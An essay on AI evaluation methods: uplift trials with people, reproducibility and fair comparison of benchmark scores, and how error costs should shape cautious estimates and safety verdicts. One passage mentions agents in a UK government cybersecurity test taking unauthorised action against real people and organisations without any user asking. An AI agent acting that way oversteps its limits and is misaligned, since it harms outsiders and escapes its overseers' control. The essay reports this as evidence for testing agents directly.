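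When a small firm builds its product on another company's model, the supplier may change a filter without warning, and the firm may first learn of it from a customer's complaint. The firm can ask the supplier for notice of changes, or pay for a version that stays fixed if the supplier offers one. If it can do neither, it has good reason to advertise a lower figure than its latest test found, or to describe what the product does without promising a rate.

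## What people can do with a model's help

A person using a model may do much better or much worse than the model does alone, so the claims "the model can do X" and "a person can do X with the model" do not imply each other.

*HAI-Eval* (2025) measured how well 45 people solved coding problems with and without AI, and how well five models solved them alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave members of the public a description of a patient and had them list conditions that might explain the symptoms. The success rates were:

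| Task | People without the model | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | 18.9% | 0.7% | 31.1% |
| Naming a relevant medical condition | about 47% | 94.9% | under 34.5% |

A tester who looked only at the middle column would have rejected the models for the coding problems, where they helped, and recommended them for medical advice, where people did worse with them. A test of a model alone usually gives it a complete, clearly worded problem. In ordinary use, a person has to provide that and then recognise a good answer. But a person can also contribute an ability the model lacks, such as noticing that an approach has failed.

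### Uplift and the comparison group

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they already had. The usual way to measure it is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers assign people by chance to work with or without the model and compare the results:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

Uplift can be negative, as in the medical study. The word also has other uses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute associates it with harmful tasks, while OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next.

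In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer to divide the success rate with a model by the rate without it, because ratios are easier to compare across tasks. However, the ratio and the difference can rank the same groups differently. If a model raises one group's success rate from 0.1% to 1% and another's from 20% to 50%, the first group has the larger ratio (10 against 2.5), but the second has the larger difference (30 percentage points against 0.9). The number of extra successes depends on the difference and on how many people try, so the difference seems more useful for most decisions.

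The ratio is also infinite if nobody in the comparison group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made something newly possible, but in a small trial it may only be bad luck. If people succeed 10% of the time without the model, a comparison group of ten has a 35% chance of having no successes.

A statement about uplift depends on the conditions of both the group using the model and the comparison group, whose tools matter as much as the model. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run uplift studies. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants, so a measured effect is "always relative to something".

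Suppose novices succeed at a dangerous task 10% of the time with a search engine, 25% with a model that anyone can already download, and 30% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over the search engine and five over the older model. An official deciding whether to block the new model should look mainly at the five-point difference, since blocking it wouldn't take the older one away. But someone who wants to know how much AI as a whole has added to the danger needs the 20-point difference.

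### Members of the public seeking medical advice

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults in autumn 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten everyday medical scenarios, listed the conditions that might be relevant, and chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The comparison group used whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

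Compared with people who had models, people in the comparison group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, a success rate of about 47%. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 1.45 to 2.13. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do. People with models chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

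Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but in conversation with participants they did so in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because participants left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants also often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct.

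A health service deciding in 2024 whether to offer these chatbots to patients as a first point of contact would have had good reason to wait. The trial doesn't show whether a hospital's doctors should use them, since doctors know which symptoms to mention. It also provides little evidence about current models. A newer model might ask better questions, or it might know more medicine but much of that knowledge might still not help patients in conversation. Bean and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

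### Experienced software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The trial therefore compared the same developers' work on tasks where AI was allowed and tasks where it wasn't. When AI wasn't allowed, they could still use search engines and autocomplete that didn't rely on a language model.

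The developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

An earlier trial at Google found the opposite. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 of the company's engineers the same complex task, and those with AI finished it significantly faster. Becker and colleagues put the time saved at 21%. Both results can be true because the people, tools and tasks differed. Becker and colleagues found evidence that their developers' familiarity with the code and the size of the projects contributed to the slowdown, and they warn that neither factor applies to much of software development.

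In July 2025, the trial's results were useful to a team maintaining a large, old project and deciding whether to budget for time savings. They were a poor guide for a start-up writing new code, as they are for anyone choosing tools now. The trial gives a more lasting reason to be careful with users' own estimates, including those used in forecasts about jobs.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the original developers took 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR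 had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

Holding back tasks distorts the result. If a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time on five of them and make no difference to the rest, it would save 25% of the total time. If the developer keeps three of those five out of the trial, the time saved on the remaining seven is only 14%. As AI becomes more useful, people will want to keep more tasks out, so the error may grow.

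### Novices doing laboratory biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published laboratory trial of this kind, which tested whether models help beginners with practical biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either only the internet or the internet and leading models from three companies. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers. Participants worked alone on a series of laboratory tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

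Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers had planned for rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined data from all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

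"No significant difference" is therefore a weaker claim than "no uplift". Vaccaro and colleagues recommend making a trial large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold increase as an example. This trial's results still make an average effect that large unlikely for novices like these, but they are consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

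A study of computer-based tasks had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 novices answer difficult biology questions and solve problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Assignment was only partly random, because ten participants alternated between the two conditions. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

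The studies suggest that in mid-2025 models helped beginners much more with written problems than with laboratory work. That is relevant to whether a lone beginner with a chatbot was likely to acquire laboratory skills quickly. An official can learn little from either study about a trained group with months to work. Such a group could divide up the tasks, get advice from colleagues and learn to use the models well. Hong and colleagues did not allow participants to get outside help or study between sessions, and they say that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case. A worst-case estimate would require different participants as well as a newer model.

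### Slow trials and faster substitutes

Hong and colleagues' trial used about 22,600 hours of participants' paid time. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight-week trial, and the researchers added both. The results came out six months after the trial ended. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026.

A benchmark can be rerun on a new model within days, but a trial needs new participants, because the old ones have already seen the tasks. Paskov and colleagues interviewed one researcher who expected even the same group to perform differently six months later, simply because people get used to AI. Companies sometimes change a model during a trial without announcing it, and another researcher noticed the same model starting to refuse more requests. Keeping AI away from the comparison group is also getting harder because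 search engines increasingly include it, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) points out.

Evaluators therefore use cheaper methods, most of which replace the comparison group with somebody's estimate of what would have happened without AI. The simplest is to ask users. In a survey by METR (2026), workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the developers who had wrongly thought AI made them faster.

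Another method is to examine records of people's work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to judge how long the tasks in 5,305 transcripts would have taken an engineer without AI. For the seven staff members involved, the estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The true uplift is probably much lower. Epoch AI, a research group that made a similar estimate, explains that engineers would build less, or something different, if they didn't have AI, so the time needed to reproduce everything they made with it overstates what they gained.

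Anthropic's contributors were producing eight times as much code as before, and METR (2026) used that figure to estimate how much more productive the company's researchers had become. Researchers also read, plan and discuss their work, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. An economic model can partly account for this. In the simplest version, uplift is 8 raised to the power β, where β is the share of the work that was coding before AI. If that share was a half, researchers would be about 2.8 times as productive. The estimate also depends on whether the additional code is as valuable as the old code.

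Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, predicting a new model's uplift from its scores, and saving new trials for spot checks and worrying cases. This would be much faster if it worked, but the medical trial gives reason to doubt it, because the models' exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. Replacing the participants with simulated patients didn't help either. They did better than real people, and their results barely predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

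*Cyborg evals*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, keeps the human participants but drops the group without AI. It would compare people using the current model with people using the next one, so developers wouldn't have to give up tools they rely on. This comparison fits a decision about whether to release or buy the newer model, but it can't show how much AI helps overall.

A trial's findings about how people use a model may stay useful for longer than its estimate of uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that laboratory studies should examine how different people work with AI, as well as whether it helps. GPT-4o's exact effect on medical decisions is now mainly of historical interest, but a company designing a health chatbot today should still check whether patients leave out important symptoms.

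### When nobody needs to help the model

There is a strong case for basing most decisions about a model on uplift, the difference between what people can do with the model and without it. Supplying, buying or blocking the model changes what people can do by that difference. A model that reads invoices with 97% accuracy offers a firm little gain in accuracy if its staff already manage 97%, although it may save them time. Similarly, a model that answers dangerous questions adds little risk if a search engine answers them equally well.

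Agents that carry out whole tasks weaken this case. If a user only has to state a goal, their skill matters much less, and a trial in which people consult a chatbot may greatly underestimate what they could achieve by handing the work to an agent. We can still define uplift as the difference between what a person achieves with the agent and without it, but testing the agent alone may now be the best way to estimate what they achieve with it. This test can also be repeated cheaply for every new model.

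The quality of the estimate depends on whether the agent's work is usable as it stands. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents working alone could often write the core of a fix for some of the projects in their trial, but left out documentation or tests that the projects required. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) similarly found that project maintainers would have rejected many of the solutions that passed a well-known coding benchmark's automatic tests. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of these problems. Until agents avoid them, a person has to correct the work, and the estimate should include that person's skill and time.

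Uplift is the wrong measure for some harms. When agents in a UK government cybersecurity test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, no user had asked them to, so we could not compare anyone's performance with and without the model. A company worried about that kind of behaviour needs to test what its agents do on their own.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to test people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. This seems worth the extra cost for the many products that fall between a chatbot and an independent agent. In the medical trial, people with models did at least 12 points worse than the comparison group at naming a condition, while the models alone did about 48 points better. A health service could not have gained those 48 points just by removing the patient from the conversation, because the models alone were given a description written by doctors,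 whereas a real patient would still have to supply the symptoms. But the gap between the models alone and people using them shows how much a better way of questioning patients might help, which neither the uplift nor the model's own score could have shown alone.

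## Scientific claims: controlled tests and fair comparisons

A researcher who asks whether a new training method improves reasoning, or which of two models is better at mathematics, often has no particular user in mind, so the test conditions have to meet other standards. Other researchers must be able to repeat the test. If the claim is about what caused a difference, the supposed cause should be the only thing that differs between the results being compared.

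### Conditions that others can repeat

Meta reported that Llama2-13B, one of its early open-weight models, solved 29% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024) reports that when other researchers tested the model, it solved 7% without step-by-step reasoning and 43% with it. They used only about 200 of the problems, but a sample of that size would typically cause an error of about three points, far too little to explain the differences. Meta had not published its prompts, so the researchers could only guess why their results differed from Meta's. The 29% may well have been accurate, but nobody outside Meta could tell what conditions it applied to.

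Publishing the prompt is not always enough. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small open-weight models on mathematics problems while varying details that papers often leave out. These included the random seed, which determines which tokens the sampling procedure draws; temperature, which sets how strongly sampling favours likely tokens; and top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens.

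| What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random seed | standard deviation of 5 to 15 points |
| Temperature | up to 15 points |
| Top-p | up to 8 points |
| Computers running the model | up to 8 points |
| Evaluation software | none for one model, 4.5 points for another |

The seed matters so much partly because some tests have very few questions. AIME'24, a popular competition test, has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, averaged 28.7% on it, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

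Suppose two models are equally good and each has a standard deviation of five points. If we run each model once, their scores will differ by ten points or more about one time in six. If we average ten runs of each, a difference that large will almost never happen by chance. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend at least ten seeds on small tests. (Extra seeds don't make 30 questions a better sample of mathematics, however.)

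Some published improvements disappeared in tests that followed this advice. Several groups had trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B further with reinforcement learning. One group had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests for its OpenRS models. In the new tests, the three OpenRS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, not significantly better than the original model's 28.7%. Of the retrained versions, only DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0% on AIME'24, showed a robust improvement across the tests.

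### Changing one thing at a time

A repeatable result may still leave the cause of a difference unclear. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether putting a model inside a scaffold makes its answers less safe. Six models from February 2026 answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. The questions came from four tests on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users' opinions to please them), and refusing harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, and analysed 60,112 scored answers.

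Two of the scaffolds lowered the share of safe answers by less than one percentage point. The third, called map-reduce, lowered it from 75.9% to 68.6%. Map-reduce has the model split a question into parts, answers each part in a separate model call, and combines the answers.

This comparison shows that map-reduce lowered the scores, but not which part of it was responsible. It might have been the extra reasoning or the splitting of the question. The separate calls also usually lacked the answer options of a multiple-choice question. To find out, Gringras ran two further experiments:

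- In one, five models reasoned at greater length without splitting the question. Their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, whereas map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points on the same questions. Longer reasoning alone therefore doesn't explain the loss.
- In the other, every separate call included the answer options. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4.

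The missing options probably explain much of the loss for those four models. Even this experiment changed two things, though, because the new prompts added both the options and an instruction to consider them.

Averages across models can hide effects that go in opposite directions. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse with it and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. The claim that map-reduce makes little difference to sycophancy would therefore be wrong for both models, even though it fits the average.

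The scoring method is also a test condition. Gringras used another language model to score the refusal test. A simpler keyword search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

Comparisons this clean are hard to find in published results. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) illustrate how nine changes, such as turning off reasoning or removing tools, might together reduce a score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps use direct measurements on that test, and each of those also involves switching to an older model. The other six are estimates from the closest comparisons they could find. The example makes it plausible that poor conditions can hide most of a model's ability, but it doesn't show how much any one condition contributes.

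### The same conditions or the best ones

Researchers disagree about whether to compare two models under the same conditions or to test each under the conditions in which it does best.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known case for testing models under the same conditions. At the time, results for different models were often impossible to compare. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model shared no tests. Even when two papers used the same test, one model might be fine-tuned on the task and the other only prompted. HELM tested 30 models with the same prompts, each containing five solved examples. Models had previously been tested on an average of 17.9% of HELM's main tasks, and HELM raised this to 96.0%.

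Their main argument is that they wanted to compare language models, not systems adapted to a particular task. If each model has its own prompting method, a difference in scores may come from the method. They also hoped that simple, generic prompts would encourage developers to build models that respond well to ordinary language and don't need "model-specific incantations". *VHELM* (2024), a later version for models that accept images, leaves out the solved examples because most ordinary users don't provide any.

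Harding and Sharadin argue that we should compare models' capabilities by finding the conditions in which each model is most successful, counting only outputs directed at the task. They distinguish capability from performance, since someone who can judge vases well may still do it badly in a dark room. They add that the same conditions can hinder different models to different degrees. Developers give models different architectures, training data and fine-tuning, so one prompt is unlikely to suit them all equally well. A test with identical prompts may therefore measure both how capable each model is and how well the prompt suits it.

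They are also unconvinced by the appeal to ordinary users, because what people can do with a model is a different question from what the model can do.

HELM's results support the premise about prompts. Meta's OPT-175B was tested on HellaSwag, which requires choosing the most sensible of four endings to a short passage. It scored 79.1% when each ending appeared in a separate prompt and 30.2% when all four appeared together. Guessing would give 25%. The layout may not explain the whole difference, because the combined prompt also contained five solved examples and the separate prompts had none. The best format varied from model to model, which Liang and colleagues describe as a fundamental challenge for fair standardisation.

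The choice can reverse a ranking. In a smaller experiment, Gringras had five models answer 70 sycophancy questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. The table gives the share of answers in which two of the models did not simply go along with the user:

| Model | Multiple choice | Own words | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

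Even when both models are tested under the same conditions, their ranking depends on the answer format. GPT-5.2 scores 15 points higher when both take a multiple-choice test, but Opus 4.6 scores higher when both answer in their own words. If each model is tested in the format that suits it better, Opus 4.6 leads by 15 points.

Some of the difference between the formats may come from the scoring, because a program read off the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the others. With only 70 questions, chance could also account for part of each 15-point lead. Sycophancy is more a tendency than a capability, but capability rankings can reverse in the same way. For example, the order of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 reverses when the scaffold changes.

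The main practical problem with using the best conditions is that nobody knows what they are. Testers can only choose the best of the conditions they try, and they may try harder with one model than with another. Suppose two models are equally good and their scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of five points. If a company tries 100 prompts on its own model and ten on its rival's, its own model will appear about five points better on average. To make the comparison fair, the company would have to search equally hard for both models, which would make the amount of effort a fixed condition. It should also choose the prompts on practice questions and use different questions for the final test.

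As a compromise, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning settings such as temperature separately for each model, then keeping them fixed across tasks. They also recommend using the appropriate chat template (the markers that show where a user's message begins and ends) for each model, and running every model on the same software and hardware. This seems sensible when the best choice for some conditions depends on the model and other conditions only add noise.

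Which design is better depends on the question. If a laboratory has already written its software and wants to know which model to plug into it, it should test both models in that software, even if one of them would do better elsewhere. Similarly, a study of how models respond to a beginner's prompts should test them with such prompts. If we want to know which model could do more for a skilled user, we should put equal effort into finding the best conditions for each. We can't answer that question from HELM's results, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that models that did poorly in their tests might do well in other conditions.

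Comparing training methods is harder because training can change which prompt works best. For instance, models trained to follow instructions rely heavily on their chat templates, while some models without that training may do better with no template. The training should be the only difference in the comparison, but using the same prompt before and after could make the training look much more or much less useful than it is.

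Researchers can solve this by testing both models with both prompts. If the newly trained model scores higher each time, the choice of prompt doesn't affect the conclusion. If it scores higher with only one of them, the researchers should report that the benefit depends on the prompt. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of compute, though, since five conditions with three settings each give 243 combinations per model.

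### Old models and general conclusions

Researchers can control their conditions carefully and still study a model that most people have stopped using. To examine how common this is, Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers on language models published between 2022 and April 2026. They found 18,574 that tested named models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding.

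Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how far behind the tested models were. Epoch AI calculates this index by combining scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model, on a scale where GPT-5 has 150. For each paper, they took the highest-scoring model it tested and subtracted its score from that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. They could do this for 12,668 papers, and the median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model from a cheaper tier. The gap grew by about four points a year.

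The size of the gap is quite uncertain, mainly because only 18.4% of the available full texts gave a test date. For papers without one, the main analysis used a date 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay would raise the median to 14.84 points, and assuming a year would lower it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median was 3.52 points. Those papers may have been done more carefully than most, so the median for the rest could be higher. Many papers also gave the model only as "ChatGPT", which the main analysis counted as GPT-3.5. Guessing the version from the date instead gave a median of 9.01 points. The typical paper was behind under all of these assumptions, but it is hard to say whether it was behind slightly or by a whole generation.

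The index is a single number, so it can't show that a model is good at law and bad at chemistry, and a specialised model may get a low score despite being excellent in its field. Developers can also train models to do well on the benchmarks that the index uses. The index score doesn't depend on the conditions in which a paper tested the model, so a paper that tested the best available model with its reasoning turned off would have a gap of zero.

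A large gap also doesn't mean that a paper's conclusion is wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the experiments, and the newest model might fail in the same way as the old one. They also found no evidence that negative conclusions tend to come from weaker models. Papers with negative conclusions were 0.29 points closer to the best available model than papers with positive ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

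Their findings about wording are more worrying. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%). They used a language model to classify the abstracts and corrected the estimate for its errors using 231 papers they had also coded by hand. The odds of an abstract making such a general claim rose by about 23% a year.

Papers often omit details that would help readers interpret these claims. Of 524 full texts about models with a reasoning mode, only 111 (21.2%) reported whether it was on. The best model available on the test date might then be a poor guide to what the paper measured, and an expert may be unable to find out from the methods section. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, to fill these gaps.

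### Why one failure says little about AI in general

Better controls make a result more trustworthy, but they don't make it apply more widely. A researcher who had tested OPT-175B only with the exam-style prompt could have measured its 30.2% accurately and published every setting, and others repeating the test would have got much the same score. It would still have been wrong to conclude that OPT-175B can't recognise a sensible ending, because the model scored 79.1% in the other format. A conclusion about all language models would have been even weaker, since it would have included models that nobody had tested.

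No experiment can test every model under every set of conditions, but broader testing still helps. If the best available models fail even with good tools, plenty of computing and prompts that a skilled team has tuned for each model, the task is more likely to be beyond current models. The researchers could then report, for example, that none of the six models they tested in March solved more than 10% of the problems under the conditions they tried. This finding would be useful and would remain true even if a later model solved every problem.

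To make a claim that goes beyond the conditions they tested, researchers need an argument that covers the untested ones. Sometimes such an argument exists. We don't need to try many prompts to know that no model can reliably determine how a fair coin landed in another room if it has no information about the toss. But if a model fails to diagnose an illness from a full set of notes, the cause might be the model, the prompt or a missing tool.

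Positive conclusions can also be too general. If one model with an expert's prompt correctly diagnoses 95% of the cases in a study, "AI can diagnose this disease" is true in the sense that one AI system can do it under one set of conditions. But a doctor who reads only the abstract may think the chatbot on the ward computer will usually be right.

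## Error costs: cautious or unbiased estimates

Even a well-controlled test leaves some uncertainty about what a model can do. People who have to act on the result often want a single figure, and the best figure depends on whether overestimating or underestimating the model would do more harm.

An estimate is unbiased if its errors average to zero. Testers make an estimate conservative by deliberately shifting it towards the less harmful error. This is a separate step from choosing the test conditions, because testers can estimate an attacker's best result or a firm's average result with or without such a shift.

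### The best single figure

Suppose we are unsure of a model's true success rate and have to report one figure, x. The loss is a for each point x is too low and b for each point it is too high. Let F(x) be the probability that the true rate is below x.

Now raise x by a small amount ε. If the true rate is above x, this saves aε, and if it is below x, this costs an extra bε. The expected cost therefore changes by

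bε × F(x) − aε × (1 − F(x)).

When x is very low, F(x) is close to zero and the change is negative, so raising x helps. It stops helping when the two terms are equal, which happens when

F(x) = a / (a + b).

The best figure is therefore the a/(a + b) quantile of our probability distribution. If the two errors are equally harmful, this is the median, which is also the mean if the distribution is normal.

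For example, suppose our uncertainty is normal with a mean of 45% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and underestimating is nine times as costly as overestimating. The best figure is the 0.9 quantile, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, or about 58%. If each point of overestimation costs one unit, the expected costs are:

| Figure reported | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| 45% | 39.9 |
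| 58% | 17.6 |
| 70% | 25.2 |
| 85% | 40.0 |

The margin more than halves the expected cost, but an evaluator who reports 85% to be safe does as badly as one who adds no margin. The right margin shrinks as the evidence improves. With a standard deviation of three points instead of ten, the best figure to report would be about 49%.

### Which direction is cautious

For misuse, the cautious figure is usually high, because underestimating a dangerous model could leave it without the safeguards it needs. The cautious figure is low when people will rely on a model for safety or medical work. If a hospital overestimates how well a model spots dangerous drug combinations, its staff may stop checking prescriptions themselves. If overestimating is instead nine times as bad as underestimating, the best figure in the example is the 0.1 quantile, about 32%.

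Some tasks, such as finding security flaws, need both figures. If a developer publishes only the 58%, meaning it as a cautious estimate for misuse, a firm checking its own code may trust the model too much. Calling a figure "conservative" is therefore informative only if the developer also names the decision it is for.

When the stakes are high, we may also need more evidence before relying on a model at all. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, argues that greater risk from error calls for higher standards when researchers check a model against the outside world. The hospital might therefore test the model on the hospital's own prescriptions, to reduce the uncertainty as well as allow for it.

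### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

The derivation assumes that somebody has set a and b. Philosophers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether that is a job for scientists. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't avoid it:

1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
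3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, in their role as scientists, make value judgements.

In Rudner's example, we should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is now called inductive risk. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) traces the term to the philosopher Carl Hempel.

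Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first premise. Suppose a scientist has to say whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A doctor may want to give it to children, and a vet may want to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so no single verdict suits both. Always applying the strictest standard would give the vet the wrong verdict. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the probability that the vaccine is safe and let the doctor and the vet decide for themselves.

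Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 93% is to accept the hypothesis that it is 93%, which again requires deciding that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, gives a reason to side with Jeffrey: uncertainty about a probability can be included in the probability itself. An evaluator who finds 4% and 10% equally plausible can report 7% without accepting either.

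Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and it would be hard to apply even with one. It also doesn't look much like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them.

### Choices made before the probability

Douglas has a stronger objection to Jeffrey, which is that scientists have to make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 dioxin study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven pathologists couldn't agree on some slides and decided those by majority vote.

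If a pathologist treats every borderline slide as harmless, dioxin will look safer, which could lead to weak regulation and harm public health. Treating them all as cancerous could impose unnecessary costs on industry. Hiding from the pathologists which rats had received dioxin would normally help, because any bias would then affect all the groups alike. But the higher doses also caused visible liver damage, so the pathologists could tell which slides came from high-dose rats, and most of the borderline slides were among these.

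Testers of AI models face similar choices, such as whether a laboratory plan with one missing step counts as a success and how to treat refusals. In the invented example of a model attempting 100 tasks, changing only how failures were treated raised the score from 40% to 62% or 75%. A reader who sees only a probability calculated from one of those scores can't adjust for how failures were treated.

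MacGillivray answers that analysts should try several plausible choices, show how much the result changes, and account for the costs of error in a separate, explicit analysis of the decision. He also asks what authority scientists have to decide which consequences are worse for everyone else. In the example, testers could publish all three scores.

This works for a few important choices but soon becomes unmanageable. Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 combinations, and testers also have to decide which tasks to write. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply to MacGillivray that no formal method can settle some trade-offs in research. That seems right, but it is a reason to publish the choices that matter most rather than leave them all hidden in one figure.

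### When the form has two boxes

Safety policies often require a verdict, such as "ruled out" or "not ruled out" for a dangerous capability, rather than a probability. Suppose a company counts a model as dangerous if its success rate exceeds 60%, and the evaluator's estimate is again 45% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The model then has about a 7% chance of being above the threshold.

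Let p be that probability, A the cost of leaving a dangerous model without extra safeguards, and B the cost of adding them to a model that doesn't need them. Adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when

p × A > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p > B / (A + B).

If A is nine times B, the bar is 10%, and the evaluator can write "ruled out". If A is 99 times B, the bar is 1%, and the same evidence requires "not ruled out". So Rudner is right that this evaluator relies on some view of the error costs whichever verdict she writes, even if she never thought about them.

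As in Jeffrey's vaccine example, the right ratio depends on the decision. A ratio of 9 to 1 might be reasonable for releasing a hosted model, which the company can withdraw, and 99 to 1 for publishing the weights, which it can't undo. A single verdict would be wrong for one of those decisions, whereas a probability of "about 7%" is useful for both. If the form doesn't allow a probability, the evaluator can give a separate verdict for each decision, as Jeffrey also suggested.

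It would be better still for someone other than the developer to set the bar before the test begins. A developer that sets its own bar has a conflict of interest, because wrongly ruling out a danger mostly harms the public, while unnecessary safeguards burden the developer and its customers. A developer that considered only its own losses would tolerate too high a probability of danger.

Another option is to avoid probabilities and plan for the worst. Under the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, we choose the option whose greatest possible risk is smallest. Jeffrey objected that this treats nature as an opponent that knows what we fear. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but had no account of when it is.

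When the concern is misuse, it makes sense to estimate the highest success rate across the conditions attackers can reach, because attackers are opponents who will seek out the most favorable ones. But no opponent controls the evaluator's uncertainty about that rate. If she assumed the worst about that too, she could never rule anything out, because there is always some small chance that the rate is very high.

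### Margins on top of margins

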